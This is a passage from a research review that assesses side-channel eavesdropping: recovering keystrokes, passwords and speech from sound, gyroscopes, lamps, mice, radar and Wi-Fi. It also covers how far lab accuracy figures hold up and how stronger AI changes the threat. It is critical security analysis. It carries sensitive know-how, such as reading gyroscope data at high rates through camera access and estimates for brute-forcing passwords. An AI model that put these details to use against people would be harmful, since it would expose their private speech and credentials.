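The mistakes may have clustered, with very few for some keyboards or people and many for others. The risk would then differ greatly from one laptop to another, which the average doesn't show. But Maurya doesn't explain the discrepancy. Until someone does, the rise from 42.6% to 72.8% is better evidence that language models help than it is of how often an eavesdropper would recover a sentence.

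The choice of text may also have made correction easier. Every participant typed the same paragraph, which begins "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and includes another well-known sentence that uses every letter of the alphabet. These sentences appear many times in the training data of language models, which could complete them from a few letters. Okada's business emails are a better test in this respect, though there were only three.

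### Passwords

Maurya and colleagues also tested made-up passwords. Language models raised the share recovered exactly by 8 to 12 percentage points for passwords that imitated people's habits, such as common words with a few letters replaced by digits. The gain was at most 2 to 3 points for random strings, which have no pattern to exploit. In the thesis's experiment on calls, adding a language model also helped less with random strings. It lowered the error rate for ordinary text to 8.1%, but for random strings only from 31.2% to about 27.9%.

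Eavesdropping can still expose random passwords, because the sounds carry information even when the language model adds nothing. The researchers report the gains for passwords but not the totals. At 81.3% per key, the formula at the start of this section gives an 8% chance of recovering a random 12-character password on the first attempt. If the adversary tries every combination of the five best guesses for each key, the chance of finding the password rises to about 59%. There are 5¹², or about 244 million, such combinations, compared with roughly 3 × 10²¹ possible strings of 12 letters and digits. A website that locks an account after a few failed attempts would stop this search, but a computer could finish it quickly if the adversary had a stolen file to check the guesses against.

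The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but the sentence results suggest they weren't. The true chance would be higher on a keyboard for which the model is accurate and much lower on one for which it is inaccurate.

Ordinary typing can also reveal a password typed on the same keyboard. Okada and colleagues leave random strings out of their threat model because their method relies on English to work out the keys. Zhuang and colleagues' 2005 program also needed English text to learn the keys, but it could then recognize random strings too. It guessed 90% of random five-letter passwords within 20 tries. Okada and colleagues did not test whether their method, which needs about one minute of typing instead of ten, could do the same.

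## Speech from objects that are not microphones

Speech consists of small, rapid changes in air pressure, which push on every object in a room. In *Lamphone*, Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues (2022) put a light bulb a few centimetres from a loudspeaker and found that it moved 17 to 55 micrometres, less than the width of a human hair. Any device that measures motion, light or reflected radio waves may therefore pick up speech. Earlier researchers had recovered sound from a vibration motor, from the read head of a hard disk and from high-speed video of a bag of crisps.

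### Detection, short word lists and free speech

Detecting that someone is speaking takes much less information than recovering the words. Recognizing words from a short list, such as the ten digits, is harder than detection but still fairly easy, because the model only has to choose among words it has trained on, as in closed-set identification. Random guessing among ten digits is right 10% of the time. To transcribe free speech, a model must pick each word from thousands and work out where one word ends and the next begins. An accuracy of 60% is therefore a much stronger result for free speech than for digits.

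Researchers often score transcription by word accuracy, which is 1 minus the word error rate. They calculate the word error rate like the character error rate, but count words instead of characters. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which the system transcribed "ill be glad to try sir he replied" as "i ll be glad to sty sir she replied". The transcript has three wrong words and one extra, and the original sentence has eight words, so the word accuracy is 50%, though a reader could guess most of the meaning.

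Loudness also matters. Every 10-decibel (dB) increase multiplies sound power by ten, so speech at 80 dB has 100 times the power of ordinary conversation at 60 dB.

The table compares five studies. *Gyrophone* (Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly, 2014) used a phone's gyroscope, which measures rotation. Ji and colleagues used the same kind of sensor in newer phones. Nassi and colleagues pointed a telescope with a light sensor at a desk lamp. *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2025) used an optical mouse, which tracks its movement by repeatedly photographing the surface beneath it. *Wireless-Tap* (Basak and Gowda, 2025) aimed a radar at a phone during a call.

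| Study | Source of the speech | Eavesdropper's distance | Vocabulary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michalevsky and colleagues, gyroscope | Loudspeakers near the phone, about 75 dB | Any, through software | 11 words | 17% correct for a mixed group of speakers, 65% for one known speaker |
| Nassi and colleagues, lamp | Loudspeaker 25–50 cm from the bulb, 75 dB | 15–35 m | One sentence | Intelligibility score of 0.36–0.52 out of 1, no word accuracy |
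| Fakih and colleagues, mouse | Loudspeaker directly under the mouse, 50–80 dB | Any, through software | 10 digits | 62% correct at 80 dB, 20% at 60 dB |
| Basak and Gowda, radar | Phone's earpiece | 0.5–3 m | 10,000 words | Word accuracy of 59% at 0.5 m, 2% at 3 m |
| Ji and colleagues, gyroscope | Phone's own loudspeaker, full volume | Any, through software | Free speech | Word accuracy of 52% |

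In every case, the speech came from a loudspeaker or earpiece that had to be very close to the object that picked it up, though the eavesdropper could sometimes be far away.

### The lamp and the mouse

The 35-metre distance reported in the lamp study applies when the source of the speech is 25 cm from the bulb. At 50 cm, which the researchers consider a reasonable distance for someone at a desk, they rate the recovered sound as fair only up to 15 metres. The eavesdropper also needs a clear view of the bulb.

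The intelligibility score measures how closely the recovered sound matches the original recording, not how many words a listener would understand. The only sentence in the distance test was "We will make America great again!", which many people could recognise from its rhythm and a few sounds. An earlier conference talk, Nassi's *Lamphone*, reported that Google's recognition software could identify speech recovered from a hanging bulb 25 metres away. The 2022 study used conventional sound processing without a learned model and suggests training a network to turn the light signal directly into text, so its results may understate what the same measurements could reveal.

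In the mouse study, learned models made a large difference. Sixteen volunteers heard no significant speech in the mouse's signal, even after conventional filtering. After a neural network had processed the signal, their word error rate was about 17%. But the researchers had selected the 32 samples, which were all spoken digits, and the network had trained on recordings of spoken digits, so it was already fitted to the kind of sound it had to recover.

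The physical set-up was also very favourable. The mouse sat on a thin membrane above a loudspeaker in a sound-isolating box, and Fakih and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound under idealised conditions. At 60 dB, digit accuracy was only about twice chance. Even at 80 dB, replacing the plastic surface with cardboard reduced accuracy from 62% to 23%. Moving the mouse also interferes with the signal, so the method works best when a person talks without using the computer. The experiment shows that a mouse can pick up speech, but it is weak evidence that a mouse on an ordinary desk would reveal a conversation.

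### Radar and the other side of a phone call

When someone holds a phone to their ear, the earpiece makes the whole phone vibrate by about 7 micrometres. A radar can measure this movement from the waves the phone reflects. Because the earpiece plays the voice of the person on the other end, the method recovers that person's half of the conversation.

In 2022, researchers at Pennsylvania State University reported up to 83% accuracy in recognizing digits and individual keywords with an automotive radar, according to SoS-VO's *Sensors Can Tap Into Mobile Vibrations to Eavesdrop Remotely, Researchers Find*. In *mmWave-Whisper*, Basak, Padarthi and Gowda (2024) moved on to full sentences from audiobooks, spoken by people who were not in the training data. Word accuracy averaged 45% at distances of 25 to 125 cm, which is lower but still progress because the task was much harder.

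The 2025 study tested a wider range of distances and several phone models. Word accuracy fell from 59% at half a metre to 2% at 3 metres, so the radar would have to be almost within arm's reach to recover most of the words correctly. The study also tested the method on a person holding a phone to their ear, which is more realistic than a phone on a stand.

The sample transcripts from 2024 show why a partly correct transcript can mislead. In one, "every avenue of the throne was assaulted with gold" became "every avenue of the home was felt in his voice". About 62% of the words in the full sentence were right, but the meaning was lost. The speech-recognition model had learned from ordinary language, so when it could not identify a sound, it tended to fill in words that formed a plausible sentence. An eavesdropper who didn't know the original could not easily tell which words were spoken on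 the call.

Basak and colleagues argue that even a partial transcript is a privacy risk, because skilled lip-readers identify only 30% to 40% of words and still follow conversations by using context. This argument is fair when the eavesdropper already knows the subject of the call and wants one detail. It is weaker for a stranger's call, because a lip-reader can see who is speaking and what they are doing, while the radar supplies only the uncertain words.

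Radar can also pick up speech from loudspeakers, which vibrate more than earpieces. Han, Huang and Ding (2025), in *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!*, report recovering intelligible speech through walls, including from speakers absent from the training data. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a survey published earlier in 2025, had concluded that limited range and wall penetration reduced the real-world threat from such methods. Ordinary Wi-Fi is less suitable. Nassi and colleagues cite two studies that recovered sound from Wi-Fi signals, but the sound was at 95 dB, more than 3,000 times the power of ordinary conversation.

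Some methods need something placed in the room in advance. The survey describes a radar system that relies on a special film. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight*, recovered conversations through telecommunications fibre by measuring how sound deforms it. Engineers use similar sensing to detect sabotage of undersea cables, according to ISPreview's *Security Researchers Turn Fibre Optic Broadband Lines into Spying Microphones* (2026). Bare fibre isn't sensitive enough to airborne sound, so Zhang and colleagues added a part that responds to it more strongly. Installing such a part near the conversation is close to planting a microphone, even though the cable was already there.

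### Why a motion sensor captures only part of speech

An eavesdropper who uses a phone's motion sensors needs no equipment in the room, only software on the phone. The main physical limit is how often the software can read the sensor. With f_s readings a second, it can correctly represent frequencies only up to f_s/2. A higher frequency f appears at a false, lower one:

f_false = |f − N × f_s|

N is the whole number that brings the result into the range the sensor can represent. The 2014 study used up to 200 readings a second, for a limit of 100 Hz. A 280 Hz tone therefore appeared at 80 Hz, identical in the readings to a real 80 Hz tone. Most of the sounds that distinguish words lie between about 200 and 2,000 Hz, so they overlap in the readings. The rise and fall of a whole word can survive, which helps a model choose from a short list, but much of the detail needed for transcription is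 lost.

The gyroscope registered an 80 Hz tone at 57 dB, slightly quieter than ordinary conversation, but a 250 Hz tone had to reach 77 dB. Recognising words was harder. Accuracy for a mixed group of ten speakers was 17% on one phone and 7% on another, compared with 9% by chance. The 65% result came from a single speaker who had recorded each word four times.

Michalevsky and colleagues concluded that apps could eavesdrop on people talking near a phone. Their evidence came from loudspeakers, including a subwoofer, which is designed to produce the low frequencies that a phone's gyroscope registers best. Ji and colleagues say that a live talker transfers negligible energy through the air to the phone's body. The original warning therefore seems too strong, at least for ordinary speech.

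The phone's own loudspeaker is a better source because it shares a case with the sensors. *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones* (2019) studied speech from this loudspeaker using the accelerometer, and *EarSpy* (2022) studied the quieter speaker held to the ear. Nassi and colleagues cite a 2020 study that recognised isolated words from accelerometer readings with 99% accuracy. Recognising even a short list of words, such as digits, can cause serious harm. If mistakes are independent, an attack with 99% accuracy would recover a 16-digit card number without error about 85% of the time, compared with about once in 1,000 attempts at 65% accuracy.

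### A permission for the sensor, not for what it reveals

When the gyroscope study appeared in 2014, neither Android nor iOS asked the owner's permission before an app read the sensor. Some web pages could read it too. An app that was denied the microphone could therefore still get some information about speech from the gyroscope, though the owner could reasonably have thought otherwise. Asking permission to use a sensor also doesn't tell the owner what a learned model might infer from its readings.

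Android has since limited most apps to 200 motion readings a second. Ji and colleagues found that apps can get around this limit through the camera. Phones use the gyroscope to steady video, and some pass its readings to any app that has permission to use the camera. Of 50 phones released between 2020 and 2026, 37 did this, 26 of them at more than 200 readings a second. Six recent models supplied 800 to 1,000, and the researchers tested speech recovery on these.

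On these phones, an app that is allowed to use the camera receives motion readings as well as the pictures the user expects, and those readings can contain the voice of the other person on a video call. Four of the six phones had Android's main privacy switches, which turn off the microphone and camera for every app. Neither switch affected the motion readings, which continued at the full rate even when the camera was switched off and the app received blank pictures.

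Because all apps share one gyroscope, opening the camera in one app could speed up the readings that another received, even if the second app had no permission for the microphone, the camera or faster motion readings. On five of the six phones, an app limited to about 200 readings a second began to receive 400 to 500. At that rate, Ji and colleagues measured a word accuracy of 32%, compared with 2% when they reduced the readings to Android's normal limit.

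The researchers trained their model entirely on simulated readings, so an eavesdropper would not need recordings from the victim's phone. They also rebuilt an earlier method and trained it on about 24 hours of real recordings from each phone. The earlier method's word accuracy averaged 37% on the phone used for training and 26% on the others, while the simulation-trained model reached 52% on phones new to it. Here, simulation reduced the gap in accuracy between familiar and new phones by exposing the model to many more hardware variations than six phones could provide.

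The 52% figure applies to a phone lying on a table with its loudspeaker at full volume. Word accuracy was 46% with the phone held in the hand, and on the table it fell to 35% at 80% volume and 19% at 60%. Earphones avoid the problem because they hardly move the phone. In the 52% result, the model recovered 68% of short grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but only 40% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry most of the meaning. A language model raised that 40% to 53%, though it also changed some words that had been right.

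Ji and colleagues propose that permissions should depend on how finely a stream of data measures the physical world, regardless of whether it arrives through the camera or another part of the system. The same gyroscope readings would then need the same permission whichever route they took, but the permission would still describe the data and not what can be inferred from it. In earlier studies, researchers recognised spoken digits and trigger words from even 200 readings a second, which is too few for Ji and colleagues' model to transcribe free speech.

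## What a laboratory accuracy figure measures

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model gets right, so it depends on the test as well as the model. In *CSI-Bench*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish six people using Wi-Fi measurements (CSI). It was right 99.55% of the time on devices included in its training data, but 59.94% on a device that wasn't.

### The number of candidates

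Telling people apart gets harder as the group grows, because each additional person is another chance for a mix-up. Suppose that each wrong candidate has a small probability q of looking like a better match than the right one. If these probabilities are independent, the accuracy among N candidates is:

A = (1 − q)^(N − 1)

A system that is 99% accurate with six people has a q of about 0.2%. By this formula, it would be right about 72% of the time with 161 people and almost never with 10,000.

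Accuracy may decline more slowly in real systems, because mistakes often cluster in a few poor recordings or a few similar people. The decline also varies by method, as the Karlsruhe team found when it re-ran older methods on larger groups.

### Near-copies in the training and test data

A test is also too easy if the test data contain near-copies of the training data, a problem known as leakage. It often arises when researchers cut long recordings into short windows to get more examples. A one-minute recording gives 19 six-second windows if a new one starts every three seconds, and each window shares half its data with the next. Suppose a program then puts a random 80% of the windows in the training set and the rest in the test set. For a test window with two neighbours, the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is:

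1 − 0.2² = 96%

*Too Good To Be True* (2024) identifies this combination of sliding windows and random splitting as a source of overestimated accuracy in activity recognition. Bhatia and colleagues used windows of the same length and spacing but split the data by whole recordings. They used 11 of each person's 17 recordings for training, three for tuning and three for testing.

Leakage can occur even if the windows don't overlap, because windows from one recording share a background and equipment. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) analyses this for systems that identify drones by their radio signals. When a dataset contains few recordings relative to the number of features, a model can memorise the recordings. Its accuracy on a random split then approaches 100%, however badly it does on new recordings. If it is 60% accurate on new recordings, the random split overstates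 its accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. According to the study, a detector advertised as 99% accurate could perform near chance in a new environment.

Varga and Cao (2025), in *Why Partitioning Matters*, rebuilt a published method for recognising activities from CSI. Three volunteers had each performed seven activities, such as walking, falling and sitting down, 20 times. When the samples were split at random between training and testing, the rebuilt network was 92.9% accurate, close to the 92% in the original paper. When Varga and Cao trained it on two volunteers and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to 60.7%, compared with 14% for guessing. The size of the drop is uncertain because they held out only one person, who may have moved unusually.

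Using the same people in the training and test sets can be fair or misleading, depending on what the researchers claim. If a family trains a fall detector on its own members, testing it on them is fair, but the result is misleading if the maker sells that trained detector to other families. Varga and Cao conclude that the network had used characteristics of the individual volunteers. This matters for privacy because it suggests that a model trained only to recognise activities can also pick up traces of identity.

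The problem also occurs outside Wi-Fi research. Varga and Cao cite a 2023 review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 fields.

### Recognising the session instead of the person

Even if researchers keep recordings whole, recording people one after another could let a network tell them apart by small changes in the room or equipment over time. The network could then score as well as one that had learned how each person walks.

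To separate the two explanations, researchers can record the same people on another day or test the network on the empty room, as the Karlsruhe team did. Bhatia and colleagues' network often mistook one participant for another with a neighbouring number. They recommend that future studies randomise the order of collection or add sessions.

In the study of six people standing still, Avola and colleagues kept the room unchanged so that the network would learn about the people and not their surroundings. This prevents the network from identifying someone by a moved chair, but it could still use drift in the equipment or differences in clothing. Keeping to one unchanged room also doesn't show how well the network would work in another.

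The 99.55% result in *CSI-Bench* comes from identification data covering six people and six places, and the paper reports no identification score for an unfamiliar place. If Zhu and colleagues recorded each person mostly at home, the network could have told the people apart by recognising their homes.

### New rooms, people, devices and days

*Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters* compares familiar and unfamiliar conditions on several public datasets. The last column shows the effect of first training the model on a large collection of other Wi-Fi recordings.

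| Task | Familiar conditions | New people | New room | New room, with large-scale pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying 11 people by gait | 96.2% | Not applicable | 50.4% | 66.1% |
| Recognising 9 gestures | 91.5% | 54.7% | 33.5% | 41.2% |
| Recognising 55 activities | 76.4% | 18.5% | 6.8% | 19.8% |

The gesture scores come from different parts of one dataset, so the differences between them are only approximate. In both tasks where the study tested new rooms and new people, a new room reduced accuracy more. In the gait test, accuracy fell only slightly, to 92.7%, when people walked a new route in familiar rooms. All the scores in new rooms are well above chance, since even 6.8% is nearly four times the rate expected from guessing among 55 activities.

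Zhu and colleagues found similar losses with ordinary household devices. Their network identified which of five activities a person was doing with 88% accuracy in familiar conditions, but only 62% with a new device and 55% in a new place or with new people. Its accuracy at identifying which of four distance ranges a person was in fell from 86% to about 30% in all three cases, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Models that recognise keystrokes also lose accuracy on unfamiliar keyboards.

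Some methods lose much less accuracy in places where they were not trained. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* describes a system that was about 90% accurate in two laboratories and a corridor when trained in all three. When the researchers left each place out of the training in turn, accuracy there was about 87%, and the error in estimated joint positions rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 cm. They tested new people separately, so this result probably reflects a change of room alone.

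A model trained in one location can also work to some extent in others. *Rethinking RSSI for WiFi Sensing* (2026) trained models on 5,224 samples from one location and one receiver, then tested them on 160,500 samples from all the others. The best method using CSI was 76.7% accurate, and one using only signal strength, a much cruder measurement, was 50.7% accurate.

There is less evidence about how accuracy changes between days. *WISE-HAR* (2026) states that moving to a new room often reduces accuracy by 20% to 30%, and that testing on a different day also reduces it. The most direct test for identification is still *MultiGait*, in which existing methods generalised poorly to visits weeks or months apart.

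A room can change even when nobody intends it to. *Less is More* (2026) describes a 12-day experiment in which researchers monitored a home through 72 radio links and avoided major changes to the room. Houseplants still grew, furniture shifted slightly, and the link that gave the best results changed over time. A system that relied on the best link from the first day could therefore have become less accurate within two weeks.

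### What other researchers can check

Varga and Cao could find the flaw in the activity study because the recordings were public and the method was described clearly enough to rebuild. Guarino, Carra and colleagues (2026), in *A survey on CSI-based Wi-Fi sensing datasets and models*, examined how often this is possible. They inspected papers, datasets and code but did not rerun any experiments. Their review shows which studies other researchers could try to reproduce, but not how many results would hold up.

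The team checked each study for four things: the name of the tool that extracted the CSI, public data, a description detailed enough to rebuild the algorithm, and public code. Very few studies had all four, so the team counted a study as potentially reproducible if it had two. They set aside 29 papers that did not meet this lower standard, although earlier reviews had cited them extensively.

About 50 studies remained, and about a third of these had no public code. Fifteen had complete public code for repeating the evaluation. Ten had only part of it, typically enough to calculate average accuracy but not to examine the results in detail. Only four had a publicly available trained model. In one case, the public code included the simpler models used for comparison but not the neural network that the paper proposed.

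The review also covers about 30 public datasets, which typically include three to ten people. About half were recorded in a single room. Few include recording dates, which makes it hard to study changes over time. Researchers who test a new method on these datasets often can't tell how well it works with a large group, in a new room or on another day.

Reproducing a figure also doesn't make it a good guide to accuracy in practice. Varga and Cao reproduced the original 92% almost exactly, then showed how much lower the accuracy was for a new person.

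### One wanted person among 10,000

Even a fair test can mislead if the thing sought is much rarer in practice than in the laboratory. Suppose that police look for one wanted person among 10,000 passers-by. The system always recognises that person, and it has a false-match rate of 0.5%, meaning that it wrongly matches one in 200 other people to them. The expected number of false alerts is:

9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50

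The system therefore produces about 50 false alerts for each true one, so about 2% of its alerts are correct. Someone with access to CCTV might still find it useful to check 51 people instead of 10,000. But if officers stopped everyone the system flagged, they would stop about 50 innocent people to find one suspect.

The same false-match rate would produce few false alerts in a home with four residents. If all four walk past equally often and the system looks for one of them, about 98.5% of its alerts are correct, because only three other people can be mistaken for that resident.

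A false-match rate is how often a system mistakes a stranger for the wanted person. The Karlsruhe test cannot provide this rate because the network had been trained to recognize all 161 people in it. The network's 99.5% accuracy means that 0.5% of its answers confused one of these people with another.

A network can have a closed-set accuracy of 100% and still misidentify every stranger. Suppose it identifies six known people perfectly, including the wanted person, but cannot answer "unknown". It then gives every stranger one of the six names. If it spreads 9,999 strangers evenly across those names, about 1,667 of them receive the wanted person's name.

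A practical system would reject matches below a chosen level of similarity. With a similarity score s and a threshold t, the false-match rate is:

FMR(t) = P(s ≥ t, given that the two recordings come from different people)

A higher threshold reduces false matches but also makes the system miss the wanted person more often. Closed-set accuracy uses no threshold because it is only the share of tests in which the right person ranked first. In *SoK*, a review of Wi-Fi biometrics, Braga, Rocha and colleagues (2025) found that studies rely on overall accuracy and rarely report false acceptances and false rejections. They also found no analysis of risk for individual users. A few people could resemble many strangers and trigger most of the false alerts, and an average would not show this.

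Very low false-match rates are also hard to demonstrate with test groups of the usual size. To get only one false alert in the crowd of 10,000, the system would need a false-match rate of about 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take about 30,000 independent comparisons between different people with no false matches. The 161 people in the Karlsruhe test form only 12,880 pairs, and these aren't independent because each person appears in 160 of them.

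### Easy tests or simple models

Many of the high scores in this field may be the result of easy tests. The loss of accuracy in new rooms supports this view, as does the lack of room for improvement on the usual tests. *FSTC-Encoder* (2026) reports that recent methods approach 100% accuracy on the official tests of a standard gesture dataset. It therefore uses stricter tests, in which each location, orientation and environment is withheld from training in turn.

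The opposing argument is that academic models, such as the Karlsruhe network, are often deliberately simple, so their scores understate what a determined adversary could do. In *CSI-Bench*, Zhu and colleagues discarded the phase of the signal and trimmed or padded the measurements from different devices to a common size. *UniCSI Towards a Universal Wi-Fi CSI Encoder for Ubiquitous Human Sensing* (2026) found that a network designed to accept each device's measurements in their original form generalised substantially better to new devices and environments. Some of the drop in performance in *CSI-Bench* may therefore come from how the researchers prepared the data.

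An adversary can also collect more data. *FuseFi* (2025) reports that recognising the activities of new people remains difficult, but five to ten labelled windows per activity from the new person bring accuracy to between 91% and 95%. Identification seems to need more data. When Bhatia and colleagues added 15 recordings from a new room to the training data, their system got 31% to 36% of recordings there right, and it needed 376 recordings from the room to get above 80%. The new data may not always need labels. *WiTTA-Bench* compares 20 methods that adapt a model with unlabelled recordings from the new setting.

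The importance of this argument depends on the adversary's access. A café owner can record the same room every day, so accuracy in a familiar room is a reasonable starting point for judging that risk. For someone outside a stranger's home, the starting point should be accuracy in new rooms, and that person may never obtain labels. A better model doesn't make a score that came from leakage valid, since a more capable model may memorise the recordings more easily.

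There is a fairly strong case that a determined adversary could recognise activities outside the laboratory, because some methods already work in new rooms and a little extra data can recover much of the accuracy lost on new people. The evidence favours the sceptics on whether an adversary could recognise a person on a later visit. The methods in *MultiGait* generalised poorly even though they were designed for their sensors and trained on recordings of the same people from other days.

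## How stronger AI changes the attack surface

The accuracy figures so far come from models that researchers have already built. A stronger model could get more out of the same signals without any change to the keyboards, routers or meters that produce them. An attack surface is all the signals and points of access through which an adversary could obtain information, and a signal that nobody can interpret adds little to it. The case that better AI widens the attack surface rests on four premises:

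1. Signals contain more information than anyone has yet extracted from them.
2. The main obstacle is interpreting signals, because capturing them is fairly easy.
3. Better models make interpretation easier.
4. Somebody has a reason to use the results.

### What a model can add to a signal

Information theory limits what any model can do with a recording. The limit is called the data-processing inequality:

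I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

When a filter or neural network works from a recording of typing alone, its output cannot reveal more about the typed text than the recording does, as measured by mutual information. If noise has wiped out the difference between two keys, no later processing can restore it.

But a model can also use knowledge that didn't come from the recording. Suppose someone types 20 letters, and the recording narrows each one down to five equally likely keys. The number of possible strings is:

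5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³

That is about 10¹⁴, compared with 2 × 10²⁸ before anyone listened. If the text is English, nearly all of the remaining strings are gibberish. Suppose a trillion strings of 20 letters could pass as English. If the recording's wrong candidates have nothing to do with spelling, the expected number of wrong English strings that also fit the recording is:

10¹² × (5/26)²⁰ ≈ 0.005

The correct string would then usually be the only one left. But if the string is random, knowledge of English rules out none of the 10¹⁴ candidates, and all remain equally likely.

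Most real text falls between these cases. The words "in" and "on" differ by one letter, but the "i" and "o" keys are neighbours, which tend to sound alike, and both words often fit the same sentence. Surnames, sums of money and appointment times are hard to guess from context and may be what an eavesdropper wants. Outside knowledge can also produce convincing errors, as in the generated pictures of rooms, where the image generator supplied the finer details.

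### Whether signals contain unused information

The data-processing inequality implies that no method can extract more information from a recording than it contains, but it doesn't specify how much that is. A poor result may mean that the recording contains little private information or that the method missed it. Better results from old recordings are therefore good evidence that earlier methods missed information.

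*UniCSI Towards a Universal Wi-Fi CSI Encoder for Ubiquitous Human Sensing*, a paper from Huawei, reports tests of single models trained on eight public datasets of human activities. A model that accepted each device's measurements in their original form averaged an F1 score of 71.6%, compared with 62.4% for the best alternative, which padded them to a common size. In one test with 12 activities in an unfamiliar environment, the new model scored 32.5% and the alternatives scored between 1.7% and 7.3%. The recordings were the same, so the older ways of preparing them had made useful information harder to recover.

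The Huawei model discards the signal's phase, partly because most public datasets include only signal strength. Phase improved the recovery of screen text in the HDMI study, so Wi-Fi recordings may contain more information than the model uses. However, hardware errors distort Wi-Fi phase, and the steps needed to correct them differ between chips.

Stronger AI helps less when the sensor is coarse, because it can recover little of the detail the sensor loses. An hourly meter reading averages away most of the trace of a kettle that runs for three minutes, and a phone gyroscope limited to 200 readings a second scrambles most of the sounds that distinguish words.

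### Capture or interpretation

Some equipment for capturing signals is cheap. In *Lawmakers launch probe into hidden "eavesdropping" risks in modern computers*, Jacobs describes a radio receiver that scientists at Tel Aviv University built in 2015 for less than $300. It could fit inside a piece of pita bread and captured cryptographic data from a laptop a few feet away. According to the congressional research memorandum released by Senator Wyden's office, the necessary equipment is easy to acquire, but less is known about the skill an attack requires.

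Some signals are already available to an adversary or easy to capture, so most of the remaining work is interpreting them. Utilities already hold meter readings, participants in a video call receive the sound of each other's typing, and Wi-Fi devices broadcast beamforming feedback that a receiver across the street can pick up.

For other signals, the main obstacle is still capturing them. The radar that recovered phone calls had to be almost within arm's reach to get most of the words, and the sleep studies used a dedicated device near the bed. A better model might work from slightly farther away, but only where the weakened signal still contains the information.

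Newer hardware can also make signals harder to capture. Jacobs reports that energy-efficient mobile chips emit weaker signals. Samy Kamkar, a security researcher who has built a laser microphone that detects keystrokes from vibrating surfaces, says that Apple and Google hardware tends to emit relatively few unintended signals. Connected appliances and industrial controllers may be less carefully designed. The second premise is most convincing for signals that companies already collect or devices already broadcast.

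### Fewer labelled examples

An outsider can often record a signal but rarely knows what caused it, so methods that need fewer labels help outsiders most. One such method pretrains a general model with self-supervised learning, then adapts it with a few labelled examples.

The Huawei team tested pretraining on eight combinations of dataset and test. With only five labelled examples of each activity or other category, average accuracy was 47.2% for the pretrained model and 29.6% for the same model without pretraining. *CSI-JEPA* (Luo, Li and Liu) reports a gain of 22.92 percentage points from pretraining in its best case. *The Universal Language of CSI* (Chen, Ou and Zhu, 2026) reports that its general Wi-Fi model is especially efficient when labelled examples are few.

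Pretraining works for other radio signals too. *Multi-Modal Data-Enhanced Foundation Models for Prediction and Control in Wireless Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a general model for locating devices indoors from 5G signals. The model had an average error of 0.8 metres, about 45% better than models without pretraining, and needed a tenth as much labelled data.

The benefit can shrink when there are many labelled examples. The table shows the Huawei model's F1 scores in environments where it had no labelled training data, after training on all the labelled examples from other environments.

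| Dataset | Activities | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiMANS | 9 | 55.7% | 55.8% |
| XRF55 | 55 | 39.5% | 39.8% |
| SHARP | 8 | 58.5% | 71.1% |
| Exposing the CSI | 12 | 47.6% | 45.2% |

Pretraining helped substantially on only one of the four. It can save an adversary much of the labelling work, but these results give less reason to expect that it will make an unfamiliar home as easy to monitor as a familiar one. *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters* found larger and more consistent gains in new rooms, but little benefit in familiar conditions, where pretraining changed accuracy by between −5.3 and +2.4 percentage points.

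A bigger model alone is unlikely to solve this problem. In *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters*, a hundredfold increase in model size brought only marginal gains. Computing power isn't the main constraint either, since the Huawei team pretrained its model in less than 15 hours on a single processor.

Data are much scarcer. The Huawei researchers gathered as many suitable public datasets as they could, and the 25 they used contain 530 hours of recordings. A company recording raw measurements in a million homes would collect that much in two seconds, from far more varied places. If such models become much better, the first to benefit may therefore be companies with access to many routers rather than an outsider with a more capable chatbot.

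Researchers have found other ways to deal with the shortage of labeled data. The sleep researchers trained their network on recordings from breathing belts and applied it to radio, and the phone study that recovered speech from gyroscopes used simulated readings. Each method depended on a good understanding of one kind of signal. None of these studies tested a single model on sound, vibration, electricity and radio together, so it is unclear whether progress with one would carry over to the others.

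### Knowledge of language

In the keyboard studies, language models turned text with many wrong letters into mostly readable English. Anyone who wants to repair damaged text, including an eavesdropper, benefits as these models improve, even though the improvements are made for unrelated reasons.

Two of those studies used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now two to three years old, so newer models might do better with poor recordings. They have less room to improve on good recordings. The method tested on four laptops already had an error of about 2% after 400 keystrokes, and in another study a much smaller model did nearly as well as GPT-4o. Tests of current models on continuous typing in a noisy room, with an unfamiliar keyboard, would show how much they improve the attack.

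### Combining weak signals

A second signal can reveal something that the first does not contain, so combining signals can raise the ceiling set by the data-processing inequality. Consider again the search for one wanted person among 10,000 passers-by, using a system that wrongly matches one stranger in 200 and produces about 50 false alerts. A second system that wrongly matches one stranger in ten would be almost useless by itself, because it would flag about 1,000 people. But if the two systems make independent mistakes, the expected number of strangers flagged by both is:

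9,999 × 0.005 × 0.1 ≈ 5

The calculation also assumes that neither system misses the wanted person. Independence can be hard to achieve. If both systems respond to the same kind of coat, they will tend to flag the same strangers, so the second will rule out few of the first one's false matches.

The results so far are mixed. In the home test of Parkinson's detection, combining many nights of breathing corrected the mistakes the network made on single nights. Combining nights removes errors that vary from night to night, but not errors that recur every night. In the Irish electricity study, meter readings added little to a questionnaire that already contained most of what the system needed.

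In both studies, the researchers also chose the sources and knew which person or home each record came from. An outsider with traces from several devices would first have to confirm that they recorded the same person at the same time. Neither study shows how well a model could do that.

### Agents in place of experts

For decades, this kind of eavesdropping required specialists. If AI agents could do that work, many more people could use the published methods. An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing programs, running them and correcting its mistakes.

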